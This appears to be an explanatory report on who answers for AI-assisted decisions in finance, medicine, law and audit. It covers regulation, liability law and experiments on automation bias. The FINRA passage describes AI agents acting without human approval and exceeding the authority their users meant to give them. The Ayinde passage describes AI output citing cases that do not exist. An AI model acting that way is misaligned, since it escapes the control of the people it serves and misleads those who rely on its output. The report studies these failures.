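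The FCA worries that AI agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). It told technology companies that they may need authorisation if their agents arrange credit, make payments or give financial advice, however the companies describe themselves. Until such a company is authorised, the Senior Managers Regime does not cover its executives. If a customer's personal AI agent applied to a bank for a loan, the bank would have a named manager to answer for its side of the transaction, but the agent's developer might not.

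The FCA added to its advice within a week, saying on 30 November that agents need clear limits to protect consumers and giving further examples of good and poor practice (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

### The American comparison

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. It has no role in a bank's personal loans, but its members face the same problem when an AI system drafts a message to an investor or helps a broker choose what to recommend. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, has a section on generative AI. Like the FCA, FINRA starts from the position that its rules are technology-neutral, so the existing duties on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply when a firm uses AI. The report creates no new duties.

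FINRA's suggestions for firms include testing a system before use, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people review outputs for errors and bias. It warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, and reason through so many steps that the firm cannot trace how they reached a result. It suggests that firms monitor what agents do, restrict what they can do, and decide where a human should be involved.

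The United States holds individuals responsible differently. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance and to designate qualified supervisors for each type of business. A supervisor can face discipline for failing to supervise reasonably. That resembles the British test, but federal securities law defines the failure as inadequate supervision of another person who broke the rules. The British duty covers an area of business, so it applies just as easily when no employee did anything wrong and the fault lay in the software. However, a British manager who wants a checklist would find more help in FINRA's report than in the text of section 66A.

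### Accountable for an unknown standard

Managers mainly complain that they are accountable without knowing how much oversight would be enough. The head of retail lending might commission an independent test of the credit model before launch and read a report on it each year. But nobody can tell her in advance whether the FCA would have expected monthly reports if the model failed in its seventh month.

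David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. Latham & Watkins is more positive about the guidance, but reports that firms have struggled to apply existing rules to new situations, even though they welcome the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific ones.

The industry doesn't agree on a remedy. TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, told the Mills Review that its members wanted targeted clarification of how the regime applies to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated suppliers are involved. Some favoured non-binding scenarios. Others wanted the FCA to clarify only where there was evidence of a problem, presumably because even informal guidance tends to become an obligation.

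The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI. It prefers outcome-focused principles because they let firms adapt as technology changes, and it believes existing frameworks already deal with many of the risks. The speed of development supports this argument. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and the middle of 2026, and a rule that specified how to test one generation might not suit the next. Reasonable steps also vary with the use. A small lender that uses AI to summarise documents needs fewer controls than a large bank that uses it to refuse loans, and a detailed rule would have to provide for both. Managers might also do only what a detailed rule required and stop looking for faults it did not cover.

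These are good reasons to keep the legal test open, but weaker reasons to say little about how it applies, because examples can be specific without being binding, as FINRA's are. The FCA could describe a lender that bought a credit model, set out what its head of lending asked before approving it, and say whether that would have been enough. The example would become outdated, but the FCA could replace it more easily than a rule.

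The complaint is also stronger for some systems than for others. The law judges managers in many fields by what is reasonable, and the head of lending has some protection because the FCA must prove its case and its own guidance warns against using hindsight. For an ordinary AI-assisted refusal, she can learn much from the TSB case and from how banks have long managed credit models. She should know why the bank chose its model, have evidence that it works on the bank's own applicants, and act when the results change. An agent that refuses loans by itself and runs on a supplier's frequently updated model is a much harder case. She may have no comparable manager to measure herself against, and the FCA would have the same problem if it tried to prove that she had failed to act reasonably.

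## How blame and liability fall on professionals, employers and suppliers

A lending officer refuses a loan in the bank's name, and the applicant may never learn the officer's name. Doctors, lawyers and auditors, however, put their own names to their work. If they make a serious mistake, someone may sue for compensation and a professional regulator may stop them from practising.

### People who sign for their work

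The General Medical Council (GMC) sets professional standards for doctors in the UK. Under its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI, and should discuss its uncertainties and limitations with patients. The GMC also expects developers, employers and doctors who create, test or update a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. A radiologist who had no part in choosing her hospital's software would therefore be responsible for how she reads a scan, while those who tested the software would remain responsible for the testing.

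The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* is slightly more demanding. Doctors should be satisfied that the tool is safe and suitable for the patient, and in some situations should obtain consent to use it. Few doctors could test an imaging model themselves, so most will have to rely on what their hospital or the supplier tells them.

Complaints involving AI are still rare. The UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council received its first four such referrals in 2025 and one more in 2026, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. One referral has led to a full investigation.

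English judges have been more precise about what they expect from lawyers. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In the first, Frederick Ayinde challenged a council's failure to house him while it reviewed his application. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five fictitious cases and misstated the Housing Act. When the council's solicitor could not find the cases, Ayinde's law centre sent a reply, drafted by Forey, that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor filed research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 cases it cited did not exist.

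The High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Forey denied using AI but later accepted that she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in web search results. The judge who made the costs order could not establish where she had found the fictitious cases, but he did not need to, because a barrister must not put such cases before a court, whatever their source.

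The court found that the conduct of the barrister, Forey, met the threshold for contempt proceedings (Lloyd, 2025, *Prompting Misconduct*), but it chose not to start them on the facts of the case (Carter and Kher, *AI & access to justice*). It also referred the law centre's supervising solicitor back to his regulator, which was to investigate how he had responded to the council and what he had done to check Forey's competence and experience. Edge (2025), who represented the solicitor, notes that the court had no reason to suspect him of deliberately misleading anyone.

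The Upper Tribunal has since given supervisors a stricter warning. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the judges said that a supervisor who lets a junior colleague file false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses false citations in their own work. Lawyers who apply to that tribunal for judicial review must now sign a statement that every authority they cite exists, can be found under the citation given, and supports the point they cite it for.

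Auditors also sign in their own names. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it called the first guidance on the subject from any audit regulator. The FRC says that the audit firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, keep full responsibility for the audit's quality under standards that existed before these tools. If a language model translates a client's contracts and omits a clause about a debt, the partner still answers for an audit opinion that overlooks the debt. According to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*, the FRC is concerned about staff misusing outputs as well as about incorrect outputs, so testing the software addresses only part of the problem.

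These duties sound alike, but some are much harder to meet than others. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and know for certain whether the case exists. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI system about a faint shadow has nothing comparable to check against, and may not learn which reading was correct until the patient falls ill.

### Directors and advice they cannot question

Company directors often rely on other people's advice, and the law allows this within limits. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a statute protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees. They may also rely on an outside adviser if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, points out that the statute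 assumes human advisers. An AI system is neither an officer nor an employee, and it is hard to call it "any other person", the statute's term for an outside adviser.

A German court has required directors to check for themselves that expert advice is plausible. In the case, which Langenbucher describes, a company's executive board raised capital by a method that a supervisory board member, a partner in a law firm, had suggested. Courts later held the method illegal. The executives said they had relied in good faith on him and his firm, but the court rejected this defence. In the UK, section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 similarly requires directors to exercise independent judgement.

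A director can test a human expert's advice by asking questions. If an opaque system forecasts that a stock market flotation will succeed, the director may not be able to find out which facts produced the forecast, so Langenbucher doubts that the usual methods of checking will work. A board could still compare the system's past forecasts with what happened. Ignoring such a system altogether would be risky, because it may forecast much better than older methods and competitors may come to rely on it.

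### Negligence and the doctor's dilemma

When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, the dispute is usually about whether the care was good enough and whether it caused the harm. In England, a doctor generally meets the required standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did (*Bolam*, 1957), provided that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997).

American courts sometimes apply the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose software marks part of a brain scan as a possible bleed, and a second look would cost £10 of a radiologist's time. If one marked scan in a thousand shows a bleed that she would otherwise miss, and each missed bleed causes £500,000 of harm, the second look prevents £500 of expected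 harm, so she would be negligent under the formula if she skipped it.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that the formula fails when a hospital buys software to detect patterns that people cannot see. On this view, a doctor could not verify the software's output, so the burden of doing so would be almost infinite and she might not be negligent. The argument is persuasive for an individual scan but less so for the hospital, which can compare a sample of the software's findings with later diagnoses at a modest cost.

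Doctors may be liable both for relying on a wrong AI recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available, according to *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026). In a 2019 *JAMA* article, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that under existing American law, doctors are fairly safe if they provide the accepted standard of care and use AI only to confirm it. But patients would then gain little when the AI's advice is better than standard care. This approach would also become outdated if following a good system became part of accepted practice.

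*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. All ten raised the concern that colleagues might rely on AI without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. One also worried about how a written record of accepting or rejecting a recommendation might affect their liability. That worry is awkward for regulators, who want the same record as evidence of genuine review.

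### What mock jurors punish

Courts have decided too few cases to show how juries would treat these doctors, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) gave American adults a short account of a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, what the software had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

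| What the software did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but many more participants blamed the radiologist when the software had been right. Participants were not significantly less likely to blame a radiologist whose software had made the same mistake than one who had used no AI.

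Some participants were also told how often the software's warnings were false alarms. When the radiologist had ignored a warning about the brain bleed, 49% of them sided with the patient, compared with 73% of those who weren't told. The effect was smaller in the cancer case. A radiologist who ignores a correct warning therefore has a strong reason to want the jury to hear about the software's false alarms.

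*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted AI advice to give the standard dose were judged less harshly than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose gained no similar benefit.

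In both experiments, participants harshly judged doctors who overrode good advice, but neither experiment found a comparable penalty for following bad advice. If real juries behave the same way, an unsure doctor has a legal reason to agree with the software. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the consequences of such a bias. In the model, a person suffers an extra loss if they take a risk against the algorithm's advice and it turns out badly, so they follow the advice too often and make less use of their own knowledge.

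These experiments are better evidence of people's first instincts than of who would win a case. The participants read a few paragraphs alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, deliberate together and decide whether the mistake caused the harm. Most malpractice claims end without a trial, and in England judges decide the rest without a jury.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a collision to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation.

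One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. They made serious errors, but the airline industry had automated most of their flying, so they had little practice at taking over from the automation.

Htin applies the idea to a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its automated system failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge. Htin argues that people cannot stay alert for long while watching a system that nearly always works, so they will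 almost certainly break a law that requires constant attention.

This is a good argument against relying on a lone safety driver, but it doesn't excuse everything a driver does. Watching a road for hours is difficult, but this driver could easily have left her television show off. Federal accident investigators similarly named her inattention as the probable cause, and they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. The injustice was less that she was blamed than that she was prosecuted while the company settled.

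*Ayinde* shows how records can protect the person closest to an error. The email dismissing the false citations went out under the name of a paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, and she appeared to have written it. Internal messages, which the client allowed the court to see, showed that Forey had drafted the email and that Hussain's supervisor had told her to send it. The High Court found her not at fault in any way. In many organisations, the equivalent evidence would be a log of what the software displayed and what the employee could change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against making scapegoats of human reviewers, because failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside their control.

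*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible overseers themselves feel. In a simulation, 274 people monitored a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, but an AI system ruled out those it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. Participants could also reject every option. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating how responsible they felt.

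People with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were about the same in all groups. The results for the AI system are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but its statistical tests show a difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

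The single-option group also made the best decisions, because the AI had always kept the correct response available in the first nine emergencies. No other restriction improved accuracy. The design that worked best in the simulation therefore also made overseers feel least responsible. A hospital or bank that copied it would get little from its human overseer beyond having someone to hold responsible for accidents.

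The participants were not trained overseers and nobody was at risk. The researchers asked about the overseer, the AI and its developer, but not about the organisation that had put the overseer there, so the experiment cannot show whether overseers would pass blame to their employers. It also measured only participants' own feelings. An employee who had only one real option may feel little responsibility for an accident even when investigators, managers and newspapers hold her responsible.

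### Employers, suppliers and the contracts between them

Compensation often comes from someone other than the person who gets the blame. In England, a patient harmed by a mistake in a National Health Service (NHS) hospital normally claims against the NHS trust that runs it, which is vicariously liable for its staff's negligence. The trust can also be negligent itself, for example if it bought imaging software without testing it or gave one radiologist far too many scans to read. The radiologist may pay nothing and still face an investigation by the General Medical Council.

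*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* recommends hospital protocols that protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. A hospital can promise not to discipline these clinicians and can pay any claims against them, but it cannot stop patients from suing or regulators from investigating. The protection would therefore be partial without a change in the law.

Contracts can move the cost again, sometimes from the supplier to the professional. Medical Protection, an organisation that helps doctors with claims against them, tells its members to be cautious about agreeing to indemnify AI suppliers. Under such a clause, a doctor with her own practice could have to pay for a claim that began with the supplier's mistake. Large customers may get better terms. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over what its AI software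 generates. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the supplier to improving its product.

A contract binds only the parties who signed it, so an outsider may still be able to sue the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer turned him down. He is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, and he alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

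In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims against Workday to continue. American employment law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. One rejection reached him in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. The judge thought it made no difference that the alleged agent worked through software. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.

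In those rulings, the judge considered whether Mobley had a case to argue but did not decide whether the software had discriminated. The rulings also leave employers' own liability intact. But they make it harder for the supplier and the employer to shift blame to each other, with the supplier saying the employer decided and the employer saying it trusted the supplier. The more of the decision an employer hands over, the easier it is to treat the supplier as the employer's agent. A supplier whose software only sorted applications by date would have a much stronger defence.

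### Defective software in the European Union

Product liability is strict, so someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so many tools that hospitals already use will remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

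Claimants may not know why an AI system failed, which makes their case hard to prove. Under the new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or the link between a defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Htin slightly overstates this rule by describing it as a duty to presume the link once the case is complex enough.

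The directive also partly addresses the problem of the moral crumple zone. Suppose faulty software misses a tumour and the radiologist, who should have seen it, misses it too. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist's mistake. It may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards, but the patient does not have to wait for that.

The directive offers the refused loan applicant almost nothing, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Discrimination or financial loss alone is not enough for a claim.

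The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people in her position. It would have changed the rules of evidence to make fault-based claims easier to bring, including by having courts presume that an operator's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that no successor is planned. Applicants who suffer discrimination or financial loss must therefore rely mainly on equality law, data protection law and national negligence law.

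### When a heavier penalty weakens oversight

Economists have built several models to test whether people check AI output more carefully when the penalty for missing an error is higher. In some of these models, a heavier penalty makes matters worse.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) starts from a 2024 American rule that bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating through their use of clinical tools. In its model, a physician chooses between two treatments, one right and one wrong. She can consult an AI system that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. If she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, she pays a penalty.

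A simplified version leaves out the cost of using the AI and the fee the physician earns for using it. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 to the patient and the wrong one is worth nothing. The physician is 80% sure which is right, so her own choice is worth 80 on average. The AI is 90% accurate for this patient, so following it is worth 90. But if she faces a penalty of 200 when she follows the AI and it is wrong, her expected penalty is 20, and following it is worth only 70 to her. She therefore leaves the AI off, and a rule meant to protect the patient leads to a worse decision for the patient.

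If the supplier raised its accuracy for this group to 95%, following the AI would be worth 85 to the physician, so she would use it again. Luan and colleagues find that raising liability first reduces AI use for disadvantaged patients. When liability rises further, the supplier invests more in accuracy for that group or makes the system equally accurate for everyone, and use recovers. They assume that the physician knows the system's accuracy for each group, and they leave out ordinary malpractice claims, which might have the opposite effect on her decision. They present no data on how real physicians responded to the rule.

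A penalty may also fail because people misjudge the risk. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases but its user believes it is wrong in 1%, she will expect a £100,000 penalty to cost her an average of £1,000 per case, when the true figure is £5,000. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that the user should bear all the liability if she judges the system's accuracy correctly. If she overestimates it, moving some liability to the manufacturer can help, because the manufacturer can otherwise profit from her mistake. Under certain conditions, this shift may also lead her to put more effort into her own judgement. The model assumes that both sides can afford to pay and that nobody can observe how hard the user thinks.

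De Chiara and colleagues are more sceptical of user liability, even though the users in their model have no such bias. They assume that an expert cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so only the threat of liability makes the developer spend more. Making the expert liable is then worthwhile only if it leads her to check the output and checking is still important. As the technology improves, it may be better to make the developer liable. The assumption fits many customers, including the UK financial firms that rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

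Bauer models penalties that firms accept by contract, not fines on individual reviewers. Suppose a client hires a firm to have experts review AI-generated work. The client cannot tell whether the experts would catch an error, but a firm that trusts its experts can promise to pay if the work fails. If the job is worth £100,000 and the client could prove only half of all failures, the firm must promise at least £200,000 for each proven failure to cover the client's average loss. The promise has no value beyond what the firm can pay or a court will enforce.

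English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that judges would count keeping capable human reviewers as a legitimate interest only if promises to pay such penalties could distinguish good firms from bad ones. But the promises can do that only if firms and clients expect judges to enforce them. With the values Bauer chose for England, the market can therefore settle on enforceable promises of about four times the loss, or on ordinary compensation only, which is too small to show which firms are good. Bauer knows of no judgment that has recognised this interest, so the figures illustrate an argument and do not predict what courts will do.

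The firm's ability to pay matters in Bauer's model, and it would matter even more for an individual employee. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer who can either check the AI's output carefully, which catches some of the errors, or submit it unread. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, careful checking catches 80% of those errors, and the effort of checking each case is worth £2 to her. Checking then prevents an error in 4% of cases, so a penalty of £50 for each missed error is enough to make it worthwhile. If the AI improves until it is wrong once in a thousand cases, the penalty has to rise to £2,500. Bastani and Cachon (2025) found the same pattern with pay. Under certain schemes, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive can grow rapidly as the AI improves.

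At some point the necessary penalty exceeds what an employee could pay, and good reviewers may refuse the job long before that. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that requiring a human in the loop without rethinking pay and accountability can create an illusion of control. Employers can reward care in other ways. A hospital could slip old scans with known tumours into a radiologist's queue and measure how many she finds. Her record would then no longer depend on real errors, which are rare. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

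## How well people catch errors in AI advice

Treating an AI-assisted decision as a person's own makes most sense if that person can spot and correct the system's errors. Researchers have tested this ability in radiologists, recruiters, lenders, civil servants and members of the public. People catch some errors, miss many others, and sometimes overrule correct advice.

### Following a machine that is wrong

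Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, they overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. A lending officer makes the first kind if she follows the software's advice to refuse an applicant whose bank statements show that he can easily afford the loan. She makes the second if she misses a forged payslip because the software did not flag it.

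Even specialists can miss many errors in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but still chose the right category only 46% of the time, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

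In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws. He concluded that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that most research suggests they cannot. The usual remedies include explaining predictions, but explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Training and explicit instructions to check the system did not eliminate automation bias either.

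People also reject good advice. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green fears that a human check this poor does more harm than none, because it reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and shifts blame to front-line staff, who become the moral crumple zone.

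Selective adherence, or following advice when it fits one's prior views, could explain some of this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

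Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They ran it soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

The three experiments tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and none found automation bias. Someone who trusts both too much would show no bias on that test and would still accept wrong advice, so the results do not necessarily contradict Green.

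### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

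On average, people with AI did considerably better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This gap was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a lending officer does.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. If people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both. If the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

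| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. People who cannot spot fake reviews, for example, also cannot spot the AI's mistakes about them, so they overrule it in the wrong cases.

This means that as a bank's model improves, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for human review, unless officers have information the model lacks. The experiments did not cover other reasons for keeping a person involved, such as hearing an applicant's explanation. They are also old by AI standards and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

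### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

In one of the largest experiments with working professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Their choices had small but real financial consequences.

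The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers as a stand-in for work. Each also received a small loan, which an investment tripled, and decided how much to repay. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would perform well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" version left out both characteristics.

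Each professional then chose between two applicants, 12 times over. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The conference version of the study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the results in most detail:

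- Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans.
- With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.
- With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not.

They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The warning evidently did not make them discount its advice.

However, the overseers followed neither system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, wrote in an earlier summary that overseers largely ignored the AI.

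Yet advice that people mostly ignored reversed the direction of the gender bias. A manager watching one professional would have seen them often disagree with the software, and might have taken this as proof of independent judgement. The discrimination was visible only across hundreds of people's choices. The professionals also disagreed with the software partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred.

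In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. That makes them an unreliable safeguard when the employer's practices cause the bias.

The experiment is better evidence of how advice influences people than of how much discrimination occurs in banks, because a few sums are a poor substitute for a job and the participants faced no customer, manager or regulator.

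Advice had a much stronger influence in a University of Washington recruitment experiment, in which members of the public chose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the system strongly favoured one racial group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias. The two experiments differed in their participants, tasks and displays, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Together they suggest that no single figure describes how often people follow AI advice.

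### Why a fairer algorithm may not make decisions fairer

Regulators tend to test an algorithm as though its predictions took effect directly. When a person makes the final decision, the outcome also depends on what that person already believes and how they interpret the prediction. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess studied this problem mathematically in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, and Gillis summarises the argument in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute.

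Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and are equally likely to repay, but one belongs to an ethnic group that the lending officer wrongly believes defaults more often. The bank's system ignores ethnicity and gives each applicant a 10% chance of default. The officer refuses anyone she thinks has more than a 12% chance of default. Because she knows the score leaves ethnicity out, she raises her estimate for the applicant from that group to 15% and refuses him.

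If the system had taken ethnicity into account and still estimated 10%, its estimate would already have allowed for any real difference between the groups. She would have had less reason to adjust it and might have approved both loans. So removing a protected characteristic from an algorithm can fail to reduce disparities in the final decisions, or even increase them. In an experiment by Gillis and her colleagues, predictions that used gender reduced the average gender disparity in people's decisions.

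The result requires the person to be biased and depends on how they adjust, so it does not show that fairer algorithms usually backfire. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the fair AI reduced gender bias, and participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI system as with none. A British bank also could not simply add ethnicity to its model, because marking an applicant down for their ethnicity would ordinarily be direct discrimination.

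Gillis concludes that regulators should require organisations to assess the whole decision-making system. A bank that tests only its model could truthfully report that the scores are fair, even if its officers refuse applicants from one group more often than applicants from another group with the same scores.

### Doctors working with current systems

Language models create a new version of the problem because they can give a well-written explanation for a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. The doctors all had 20 hours of training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

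Doctors who received only correct suggestions scored about 85% on average, compared with 73% for those who received some wrong ones. Their training did not fully protect them from the errors. But the experiment had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be because the second group got less help, not because the errors harmed their reasoning.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a much larger study, tracked nearly 400 radiologists in their ordinary work as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It covered more than 100,000 scans. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

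There are at least three possible explanations for the fall. The software may have improved, the radiologists may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. The last explanation is plausible because the number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled over the period, but the time they took to diagnose each scan remained stable, which counts against it. Rejection rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not show whether the clots were there.

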